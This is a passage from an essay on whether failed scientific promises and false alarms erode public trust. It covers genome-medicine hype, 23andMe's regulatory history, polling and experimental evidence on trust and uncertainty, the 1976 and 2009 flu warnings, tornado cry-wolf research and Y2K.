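The goal also kept changing, so supporters could move on from each disappointment. Caulfield observes that the "genetic revolution" was first going to be gene therapy, then tests for powerful risk genes, and then personalised medicine. No patient died because a forecast was late, so personalised medicine had no equivalent of the death that brought down gene therapy.

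Researchers who had doubts often kept quiet. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, report that the most common message they got from colleagues was some version of "I agree with you, but can't speak up publicly". These colleagues feared losing grants or upsetting their deans. People who write to two well-known critics are not a random sample, but Caulfield tells a similar story. A senior geneticist once told him to stop questioning the clinical value of personalised medicine, or the money would go to stem cells.

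Ordinary people may never have believed the boldest claims, and so had little reason to be angry about unmet promises. Bubela (2006), in *Science communication in transition*, wrote that most of the promised products had yet to appear, but that the public had kept "relatively calm heads" and a realistic view of how much genes matter.

So the loss of support that Evans and his co-authors warned about has not happened. They also worried about misdirected money, and the absence of a backlash may have made that problem worse. Joyner and Paneth argue that obesity, mental illness, opioid addiction and pollution were given lower priority than the genome. Nobody can say for certain what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, but if they are right, the hype harmed people who had no idea it affected them.

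### Selling tests to the public

Companies began selling predictions before the science behind them had matured. A customer could order a kit online, post back a sample and get a report on their risk of disease without involving a doctor. Collins tried this and found his results "rather riveting", though he thought many of the predictions had limited medical value.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the companies twice by posing as customers. In 2006 it bought tests from four websites that offered diet and lifestyle advice, inventing 14 customers but using DNA from two people, a baby girl and a 48-year-old man. Some sites recommended "personalised" supplements costing about $1,200 a year that were much like ordinary vitamins costing about $35.

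The second investigation, in 2010, was closer to what Collins had forecast. The GAO paid four companies between $299 and $999 a test and sent each one samples from the same five people. The companies often disagreed. Different companies told one man that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average and above average. Another donor, who had worn a pacemaker for 13 years because of an irregular heartbeat, was told he had a reduced risk of that condition. The laboratories could have read everyone's DNA correctly and still produced these results, because each company chose its own handful of variants with weak effects and its own way of adding them up.

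23andMe, a Californian company, became the best-known seller. By 2013 it was charging $99 and advertising reports on 254 diseases and conditions. That November the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the service, which the agency regarded as an unapproved medical device. The FDA was especially worried about the reports on BRCA genes, some variants of which greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. A woman with a false positive might have her breasts removed unnecessarily, and one with a false negative might skip screening she needed. The FDA wrote that after more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails, it still had no assurance that the company had shown its tests to be accurate for their intended uses.

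23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers within weeks but kept selling ancestry reports. It then sought FDA authorisation one claim at a time. In 2015 the agency authorised a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. In 2017 it authorised reports on genetic risk for ten conditions, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's. In 2018 it authorised a report on three BRCA variants found mostly in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. More than a thousand BRCA variants are known, so the FDA stressed that a negative result didn't rule out an increased cancer risk.

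The rules covered the company's claims but not the raw data, which customers could download and take to other websites for interpretation. In 2018 the laboratory Ambry Genetics rechecked variants that 49 patients had found in raw data from consumer tests, and 40% of the variants were false positives. The patients' doctors had requested the checks, so the rate may be lower among customers in general.

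Privacy problems and a poor business finished 23andMe as a listed company. In 2023 hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts. They then used a feature that connects customers with their genetic relatives to collect information on about 6.9 million people. The company had also never made a profit, partly because a customer needs only one test. It was worth about $6 billion at its peak in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

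23andMe's DNA data on some 15 million customers was now for sale. More than two dozen states sued to require customers' consent before a sale, and about 1.9 million people asked the company to delete their data. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million, and the sale closed in July 2025. Many customers who had put up with years of doubtful health predictions left when they thought a stranger might own their DNA.

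### Claims that someone can check

Clinton and 23andMe drew on the same science, but only the company had to answer for what it said. If a company claims that its test detects a raised risk of breast cancer, the FDA can check whether the laboratory reads the variant correctly, whether women with that variant get the disease more often, and whether customers understand the report. There is no comparable way to check the claim that genome science will revolutionise the treatment of most diseases, because a supporter can still say that the revolution is on its way.

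Collins's forecasts fall somewhere between the two. To his credit, he gave dates, so his forecasts can be checked. But he often chose words such as "available" that set a low bar. Predictive tests for common diseases were on sale in 2010, as he had forecast, but that same year the GAO's donors got contradictory results. If he had forecast that two laboratories would agree about the same person's risk, he would have been wrong, and the companies' customers would have learned something useful.

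23andMe made specific claims and lost most of its health business for nearly two years, while the people who made the vaguest promises about the genome suffered no loss that anyone has been able to measure. Speakers who notice this have a perverse incentive to stay vague, unless their audience insists on claims it can check.

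## Do failed promises lower public trust?

In 2013 Zubin Master and David Resnik looked for evidence that hype erodes public trust in science or support for funding it, and found no published study that showed this. Most authors who write about hype assume that when promised cures don't arrive, people notice, resent it, and stop believing scientists or wanting to pay for their work. Master and Resnik concluded that nobody had tested this assumption, not that hype is harmless.

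Researchers have only partly tested the warning that failed promises lower public trust. They have good polls, several experiments on related questions, and one experiment that comes close to testing a broken promise. Most of this evidence suggests a smaller and more selective loss of trust than the warning usually implies.

### Why the study is hard to do

It is hard to measure whether the promises made about the genome in 2000 lowered trust in scientists. A researcher would need to find people who heard the promises, believed them and later noticed that they had failed, and many people will not meet all three conditions. She would also need to know how much these people trusted scientists before 2000, and to compare them with people who never heard the promises, although the whole country saw the same news. Over the next twenty years, a pandemic and several bitter elections will also have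 changed what people think of scientists.

The researcher then has to choose whether to measure credibility, trust or support. Hype may also raise support for years before lowering it, so the answer could depend on when she asks.

An experiment provides a comparison group, but it tests only a brief exposure. Participants read an invented announcement and answer questions a few minutes later. General trust in science hardly changes in response to one message. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* reports a randomised trial of whether scientists lose trust when they add advice to a finding, and the average score for trust in science was 3.72 both with and without the advice. If a similar experiment found that hype had no effect, that might only mean that a single message doesn't change people's opinion of science.

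### Polls on gene therapy and gene editing

Polls can at least show whether support collapsed. In a 2016 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Robert Blendon of Harvard and two colleagues analysed 17 American polls from three decades. Becker's Hospital Review's *What does the public really think of gene editing?* reports that between 65% and 87% of respondents supported gene therapy to cure otherwise fatal diseases. The range covers different questions, so it is not a trend, but some of the polls were taken before Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 and some after.

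| Year | What pollsters asked Americans about | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Changing human cells to cure a usually fatal genetic disease | 83% | 14% |
| 1992 | Changing human cells to cure a usually fatal disease | 87% | 12% |
| 2016 | FDA approval of gene therapy treatments | 59% | 30% |
| 2018 | Gene editing to prevent or cure a genetic disease in an adult | 56% | 17% |
| 2021 | Gene editing to treat a serious disease a person already has | 71% | 10% |

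The two early figures come from surveys by the US Office of Technology Assessment and by March of Dimes/Harris Research. The 2016 figure is from *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2016), and the last two are in the Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls*.

The polls show little sign that opposition to gene therapy grew, though enthusiasm may have cooled somewhat. Support was lower in the later polls, which could mean that failed promises lost the field supporters, but the questions had also changed. In 2016, interviewers told people that gene therapy might cause health complications and that some consider it unnatural, then asked whether a regulator should approve it. Some later polls also made it easier to give no opinion, and 18% of people in 2021 were not sure. Excluding the question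 about the FDA, opposition was 12% to 14% in the early polls and 10% to 17% in the later ones.

A deeper problem with using these polls as evidence about hype is that they don't measure whether people expect a cure to arrive. *Public Opposes Human Germline “Enhancement” by Overwhelming Majority*, the Center for Genetics and Society's commentary on Blendon's article, points out that hypothetical questions assume success. Someone who has come to doubt every promise made since 1990 might still say yes to curing a fatal disease.

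The newest survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), at first looks worse for the field. It covered 2,517 American adults in October 2025. About 60% thought human gene editing would benefit society, but 86% thought it would be risky for society. Only 41.0% supported federal funding for research on it and 41.4% opposed such funding, whereas in 2016 64% had wanted the government to fund research on gene therapy.

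Support probably did not fall by 23 points. Renner and colleagues told respondents that gene editing can include changes that pass to a person's children and changes that enhance human traits, both of which Americans like much less than treating a sick patient. The 2016 poll also asked a more comparable question, about funding research on changing the genes of unborn babies to prevent serious disease. On that question, 44% were in favour and 51% against, close to the 2025 figures. Support also differed by party in 2025, when 54% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans supported federal funding. Both parties heard the same promises, so disappointment alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

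Embryonic stem cells offer a cleaner test, because Gallup has asked Americans nearly the same question about them every year. The share who found medical research on them morally acceptable was 60% in May 2005 and 61% in May 2006. Between those two polls, Hwang Woo-suk's university found that his cloned stem cells were a fraud. The share was 64% in 2007 and 63% in 2024, when most of the cures that campaigners had promised two decades earlier had still not appeared. Neither the fraud nor the long wait turned Americans against the research, though the polls don't measure whether they still expect the cures.

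### Trust in scientists generally

The General Social Survey, the longest US record of trust in science, goes back to 1973. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that more than 80% of Americans have had at least some confidence in the scientific community throughout those fifty years, which include the gene therapy scandal, the genome announcement and the stem cell campaigns. The share with "a great deal" of confidence did not fall sharply until 2022.

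The decline in trust fits the timing of the pandemic much better than that of any broken promise about cures. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in 2020, 73% in 2023 and 77% in its latest survey, with Democrats at 90% and Republicans at 65%. Trust in other institutions also fell over those years, and *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that confidence in science was still high compared with confidence in most of them.

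Medical scientists made most of the promises in question, and the trend in public confidence in them is mixed. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 84% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in medical scientists in 2016, compared with 79% in October 2025. But the share with a great deal of confidence rose from 24% to 29% over the same period, after peaking at 43% in April 2020. Trust in science may be faring worse in other countries. *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury) reports that a survey of more than 140,000 people found declines around the world, with the United States an exception.

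The polls are good evidence against the claim that biomedical hype has destroyed trust in science as a whole. But we can't tell from them whether stem cell researchers have become less credible about stem cells.

British data suggest why a late cure might do so little damage to general trust. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a survey of 4,262 adults by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. It found that trust depends less on how people judge scientists' expertise than on whether they feel that scientists are on their side. While 63% of people rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher, only 42% did so for scientists in government and 34% for those in private companies. If the survey is right, a missed forecast, which is a failure of expertise, should damage trust in a scientist less than the suspicion that he made the forecast to raise his company's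 share price.

Studies closer to medicine have similar findings. *The commercialization of university-based research* cites an Australian study in which support for and trust in stem cell research eroded when the scientists worked in a private organisation with private money, regardless of where the stem cells came from. A survey of more than a thousand people in Alberta found that ties to industry quickly eroded trust in university research on human tissue.

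### Exaggeration in the news

*The hype effect* describes an experiment that varied the amount of hype in news about AI. The researchers showed 622 Americans one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or finance, with no hype, a little or a lot, and with good or bad outcomes. Neither the amount of hype nor whether the outcomes were good or bad had much direct effect on how credible viewers found scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious afterwards rated scientists, journalists and news outlets as less credible. That could matter for warnings, which are more likely than promises to make people anxious, though anxious viewers may have been more distrustful to begin with. Participants never found out that the hype was wrong, so the experiment did not test how disappointment affects trust.

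Exaggeration may not even help a press release get into the news. Petroc Sumner and colleagues, who found much overstatement when they compared press releases with papers, saw little evidence that the exaggerated releases got more coverage. The group then ran a trial, published in *BMC Medicine* in 2019, with nine press offices and 312 health press releases. Some releases kept their original wording. In others the researchers matched the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or did both. The press offices did not always use the changes. Of the releases assigned to matched claims, 55% made the news, the same share as of the rest, and the resulting news headlines were somewhat more accurate. Universities that leave out caveats to get attention are probably making their releases less accurate without getting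 more coverage.

### A confident claim that fails

The closest study to the one Master and Resnik wanted is *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022). In November 2020, before most people knew how well any COVID-19 vaccine worked, the researchers asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing one. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then read that a week had passed and that, according to the most reliable research, the figure was nearer 40%.

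After the announcement, people who had read the cautious version trusted the representative as much as those who had read the confident one. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the confident version. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small to moderate. Willingness to take the vaccine followed the same pattern.

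The cautious announcement was wrong too, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. The representative who gave the range still lost less trust, perhaps because people had been told the figure might change. This is encouraging for anyone who has to make a forecast that may well be wrong.

This experiment has several limitations. The vaccine was imaginary and the wait lasted minutes. The participants were mostly women, had an average age of 35, and had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the range may not have been what helped. Nobody followed up with the participants a month later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, still lists long-term effects among the topics that need research.

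Batteux and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on financial forecasts that turned out to be wrong. People thought less of forecasters who had not acknowledged any uncertainty, but they did not pull out of the investment. Similarly, genome research kept receiving money even as its promised dates slipped. In a similar test with geological forecasts, however, forecasters who had sounded certain lost no more credibility than those who had not sounded certain.

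*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% felt that key information was missing, such as the uncertainties and harms. The survey supports the experiment only weakly, because it had no comparison group and people are not always good judges of what changed their minds.

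### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. In one, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. They saw either a single number, the number with a range, or the number with a sentence warning that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the single number, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

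Across the four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in whoever produced it. The vague sentence lowered both more. The word "estimated" made no difference to trust, apparently because readers did not see it as a sign of uncertainty. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, confirmed that mentioning uncertainty without quantifying it lowers trust in the information more than giving a range does.

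The result also held outside the survey panel. On 15 October 2019 the BBC News website randomly showed its readers different versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw the rate with a range, as 3.9% ("between 3.7% and 4.1%"), trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw only 3.9%. Forecasts of next decade's technology have much wider ranges and much less evidence behind them than a current unemployment rate, so people might well react differently to those ranges.

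*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out benefits, harms and gaps in the evidence. For COVID-19 vaccines, people trusted both kinds equally. For nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but the persuasive message left readers more supportive of the technology. Speakers may therefore need one message to win support now and another to be believed later, which helps explain why hype persists even when the people behind it know better.

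### Admitting error

Telling people that science has gone wrong can lower trust. *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science* describes an experiment in which 4,497 Americans read different kinds of news story. Stories about problems reduced trust in scientists. Stories that described science as broken or in crisis had the widest effects, while stories about a dishonest researcher, or about scientists investigating a problem, had narrower ones. This may partly explain why Hwang's fraud did so little harm to his field, since readers could blame one man.

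It also matters who admits the problems. *No harm in being self-corrective*, by the psychologist Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues, found that researchers seemed more trustworthy and credible to the public when they criticised their own work and said they intended to reform. In an earlier study, though, people trusted psychology less after hearing about its proposed reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that these were not already normal practice.

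*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes similar work by the communication researcher Jakob Jensen. People who read news stories about research rated the scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists themselves pointed out the limits of their work. But experts tend to be less credible when they disagree with each other than when they agree that the matter is uncertain. Someone who corrects their own forecast early will probably keep more credibility than someone whose rivals correct it. However, none of these studies followed a real speaker who had made a real promise.

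### Exaggeration and grants

Evidence from grant applications suggests that overselling is not reliably penalized, even by the people who read scientists' claims most closely. A 2024 study in *PNAS* by Hao Peng, Brian Uzzi and two colleagues examined funded and rejected proposals to the NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. Proposals with a higher share of promotional words were more likely to win money, with up to twice the chance of funding.

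This doesn't prove that promotional words helped win the funding. The more promotional proposals also tended to be more innovative and to produce more frequently cited research, so some applicants may have been enthusiastic because they had good ideas. Promotional words can also be accurate, since some proposals are groundbreaking. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expert reviewers recognize hype and mark it down. A young researcher who toned down her application because of warnings about lost trust would be risking her funding to prevent a harm that nobody has measured.

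### Whose confidence?

"Public trust" lumps together people who have very different reasons to care about a failed promise.

The best evidence of lost confidence concerns investors, who read the promises closely, lose money when the promises fail and can pull out the same day. Many pulled out of gene therapy, but its safety problems make it hard to tell whether failed promises were the cause.

There is good evidence that regulators lost confidence, but not that failed promises were the reason. After Gelsinger's death, officials acted because researchers had hidden harms from them.

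Funding agencies seem to be the most forgiving. The NIH kept its gene therapy budget roughly level after its own panel complained of overselling, and the figures on promotional language suggest that there is still an incentive to oversell. Grants fell after the later deaths and cancers, so agencies probably respond more to harm, or to the scandal around it, than to delays.

Researchers have studied patients least, though patients have the most to lose. Paul Gelsinger describes his loss of trust convincingly, but it followed his son's death, not only a failed promise. Some patients respond to a failed promise by looking for a clinic that will sell them the treatment anyway. Finding out how often disappointment leads to each response would require long interviews with people who waited for a particular cure.

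The belief that failed promises cause a lasting loss of trust among the general public is mostly an assumption. Californians voted for more stem cell funding after the first promises had failed, and polls show no collapse in support for the research. Experiments suggest that people trust a speaker less if he sounded certain and turned out to be wrong. But in ordinary life few people remember who made a promise ten years ago, so he may never lose their trust.

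## Does a failed warning cost as much as a failed promise?

Gene therapists, stem cell campaigners and genome scientists mostly made promises, while people who talk to policymakers about AI risk mostly give warnings, and critics already accuse some of them of raising false alarms. The reaction to a late cure may be a poor guide to the reaction to a harm that never arrives. Public health offers a closer comparison. In 1976 and 2009, officials warned of a flu pandemic and governments bought vaccine. The first pandemic never came, and the second was much milder than many experts had feared.

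### The swine flu that didn't spread

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new flu virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed more than half a million Americans. One soldier died, and the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account of what followed. David Sencer then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency.

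The CDC's advisers thought a pandemic was possible, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. They had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to produce them. One adviser wanted to make and stockpile the vaccine. The CDC instead recommended vaccinating the whole population, and a memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed and announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines.

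No swine flu turned up outside Fort Dix. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against lawsuits, which suggested to the public that something was wrong with it. Then doctors began finding Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, ten weeks after it began, when about 45 million people had received the vaccine. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the excess risk as about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be some 450 people.

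Two months later the incoming health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer. He also commissioned a review, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), whose summary describes a "progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities".

The effect on budgets was less clear. The programme cost about $137 million, though newspapers reported $1.9 billion because Congress had put the money in a larger spending bill. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the government then wrote its first pandemic plan and started buying ordinary flu vaccine for people at high risk. Clinics used only about 1 million of the 3.4 million doses bought for the first winter, and more than 1.4 million of the 2.4 million bought for the second. Tight budgets ended the purchases after 1980. The unused doses may show that people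 had become wary of flu shots, and *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* suggests this when it refers to lasting effects on vaccine-seeking, but the scheme was new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

Sencer and J. Donald Millar still thought the government had been right to act, because overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had publicly predicted a possible pandemic and pressed for immediate vaccination, also defended his advice in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. All three men had reputations to protect, but their argument for making the vaccine is sound. Giving it to 45 million people is harder to justify, because nobody outside one army base had caught the disease. Stockpiling the vaccine, as one adviser had wanted, would have prepared the country without exposing people to the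 vaccine's risks before a pandemic arrived.

### The pandemic that was milder than feared

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a new strain of H1N1 flu a pandemic. The virus did spread around the world, and the early evidence was alarming. Of 899 people hospitalized with it in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. That August, advisers to President Obama described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle and top of that range proved about five times too high. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* reports estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths worldwide, similar to a mild ordinary flu season, though far more of the victims were young.

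Much of the vaccine arrived after the main waves of infection had peaked, and many countries had large quantities left over. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across Europe, passed a resolution titled *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*. It accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger, and health authorities of wasting public money and causing "unjustified fears". The legislators suspected that drug companies had influenced the decisions, and worried that people would disregard official advice in a worse pandemic.

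A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the report on the 1976 programme, answered these charges in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO, and argued that critics could fairly judge the warning only by what experts knew when they gave it. The committee was not wholly independent, because WHO had set it up, but it did criticise WHO. WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, although five of them had declared possible conflicts of interest. It had also changed online documents without explaining why, including one that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". As in the gene therapy scandal, secrecy made an honest mistake look like wrongdoing.

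The officials came off better than Sencer had. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, won a second term in 2012.

The effect on vaccination varied by country. Verger, Fressard and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*, used insurance records of vaccines pharmacies supplied. The share of French people over 65 who got the ordinary flu vaccine had been rising before the pandemic. It fell by 12% the following winter, and by 13% to 25% in most groups of younger people with chronic illnesses. Coverage had not recovered by 2015/16 in the groups that new official recommendations did not affect. Verger and colleagues call this "a prolonged confidence crisis".

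The fall was smaller in Germany. *Barriers to pandemic influenza vaccination and uptake of seasonal influenza vaccine* (Böhmer, Walter and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys in which uptake of the seasonal vaccine among people aged 60 and over went from 52.8% before the pandemic to 50.6% after it, which is within the margin of error. Uptake among health workers fell from 30.5% to 25.8%. Only 8.8% of German adults took the pandemic vaccine. The most common reason for refusing it was fear of side effects. The next was a belief that it was unnecessary, and only the people who gave this reason clearly doubted the warning.

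Responses to the same WHO warning also differed widely between countries during the pandemic. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012), a telephone survey, found that 41% of American adults had taken the pandemic vaccine, compared with 12% in France. National campaigns and attitudes to vaccines must therefore have mattered a good deal, and WHO's mistake about severity can't explain all of the French decline.

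### A warner who hesitates

The 2009 H1N1 episode may have done its most serious harm five years later. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare an international emergency until August, when there were almost 1,800 reported cases. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts, criticised "significant and unjustifiable delays". According to an article on the panel's report in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, WHO was "smarting from criticism" that it had been alarmist about H1N1.

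CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* reports other reasons for the delay. Officials worried about angering the African governments involved, harming their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO was also short of money. Its member states had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by 51% for 2014–15, but their contributions had been frozen for years, so it is hard to blame the cut on H1N1. The criticism over H1N1 was probably one of several causes of the delay. Even so, the episode shows that a false alarm can delay the next warning as well as make the public less likely to heed it.

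### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to heed warnings less after false alarms. Weather researchers have studied it most, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and can check them all within hours. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States were false alarms over one recent five-year period.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compares casualties from 1986 to 2004 with local false alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. A typical difference in the rate (one standard deviation) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Casualties are a better measure than interview answers, but the records don't show whether the dead had ignored a warning.

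Surveys disagree. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) called the earlier evidence "incomplete and inconclusive". In their own survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Both false alarms and tornadoes that struck without warning lowered people's opinion of the forecasters.

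In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) studied tornado warnings in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, people who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice the errors and also take tornadoes seriously.

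The cry-wolf effect is probably real but modest, and it may depend more on the errors people notice than on the actual error rate. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the effect in experiments, says only that a lot of research "hints" that too many false alarms make people reluctant to respond (Nautilus, *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*).

Forecasters may be able to reduce the loss of trust after false alarms by giving the odds. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington found people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability. Someone who hears that a storm has a 30% chance of hitting knows in advance that it will probably miss.

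Tornado research is a limited guide to warnings about pandemics or new technology. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, and people in the American South have seen the damage tornadoes do. People may be less tolerant of mistaken warnings when heeding them would require a government to spend billions on a danger nobody has experienced.

### The prevention paradox and the year-2000 bug

A warning that leads to successful prevention looks like a false alarm afterwards. This is the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists also use that phrase for a different idea, and some people prefer "preparedness paradox".

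The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments rewrote or replaced the software, spending roughly $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the alarm had been unjustified.

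Programmers reply that little went wrong because they had fixed the Y2K bug. They knew it was real because systems had failed when they set test clocks forward. Some unrepaired systems failed, including one in Sheffield, England, which miscalculated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy, and to many small businesses, that did much less and had few problems. Defenders answer that these places depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies made for everyone.

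The repairs to critical systems were almost certainly worth making, but some of the money probably went to systems that could safely have failed and been fixed the next day. The experience of people who did little is the best evidence of how much of the spending was necessary, though it can't show what would have happened if everyone had done little.

A warner can also abuse the paradox, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the harm. That excuse needs evidence that the precaution was in place in time and could have worked. It fails for 1976, since the virus had apparently died out months before anyone was vaccinated, and mostly fails for 2009, when much of the vaccine arrived too late. It is more plausible for Ebola. The worst projections of 2014 did not come true, but the panel noted that governments had by then sent help, which made it possible to control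 the outbreak better.

### Why a good warner usually looks wrong

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and completely prevents a harm that would cost 50. If the probability of the harm is *p*, the precaution saves 50*p* on average, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 2%.

Suppose a careful expert gives 20 independent warnings of this kind, each with an accurate probability of 10%. Acting on all of them costs the government 20 units and avoids an expected loss of 100 (20 × 10% × 50). The government is therefore 80 units better off on average, even though about 18 of the warnings were false alarms. If the precaution worked only half the time, it would still avoid an expected loss of 50 for a cost of 20.

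The expert's public record will look terrible. If each of the 20 harms independently had a 10% chance of happening without action, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that none would have happened anyway. If the government acts every time and the precautions work, none will happen, and a journalist can truthfully write that the expert has been wrong 20 times out of 20.

The CDC's 1976 memo used much the same reasoning, which is safe only if every harm is included. The vaccine also caused illness, and the false alarm damaged credibility. To include credibility in the example, we can compare two warnings. Acting on a 3% warning gains half a unit on average (50 × 3% − 1), and acting on a 10% warning gains 4. The expert should keep quiet about the first if giving it raises the chance that people will ignore the second by more than about 12 percentage points. The cry-wolf effect is therefore a reason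 to skip marginal warnings, but not to wait until the harm is likely.

A careless warner can use the same arithmetic to excuse false alarms. If someone also says 10% each time when the true figure is 1%, acting on all 20 warnings costs 20 units and avoids an expected loss of only 10. Yet the careless warner will have about 20 false alarms and the careful one about 18, and most people would regard those records as equally bad.

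If nobody acts on the warnings, the outcomes will sometimes distinguish a careful warner from a careless one. Two harms in 20 warnings are about 18 times as likely under the careful warner's odds, while no harms are about seven times as likely under the careless one's. More warnings give better evidence, but a person who warns about rare disasters may give only a handful in a career.

An audience therefore has to consider more than the number of false alarms. If the warner wrote down a probability and a deadline beforehand, others can check calibration over many cases. The harms should also happen more often after warnings than without them, since someone who warns about everything will never miss a disaster. Comparison with places that ignored the warning can show what the precaution prevented. A careful warner also says what evidence would change the advice, and changes it when that evidence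 appears. In 1976, officials kept trying to vaccinate everyone even as months passed without a case outside Fort Dix.

### How warnings differ from promises

| | Promise | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains if people believe it | Usually the speaker, through grants, sales or investment | Mainly the people at risk, though sellers of the remedy and researchers who study the danger may gain too |
| Who pays if it is wrong | Funders, investors, and patients who wait or buy too early | Whoever paid for the precaution or was harmed by it, and often the official who urged it |
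| Whether anyone can check the outcome | Yes, if it has a date and a clear test | Only partly, because the harm may have been unlikely, late or prevented |
| What happens if people heed it | It becomes more likely to come true | It becomes less likely to come true |

The division isn't perfect. Vaccine makers profited from the 2009 warning, and a sincere scientist may promise a cure without gaining anything. But the table helps explain why these speakers fared so differently. Sencer lost his job within a year of the warning at Fort Dix. Francis Collins, whose forecasts about the genome were mostly late, became director of the NIH. Two careers are weak evidence, particularly since Chan kept her job, but people who acted on Sencer's advice had something more definite to complain about than people who had only waited for Collins's medicine.

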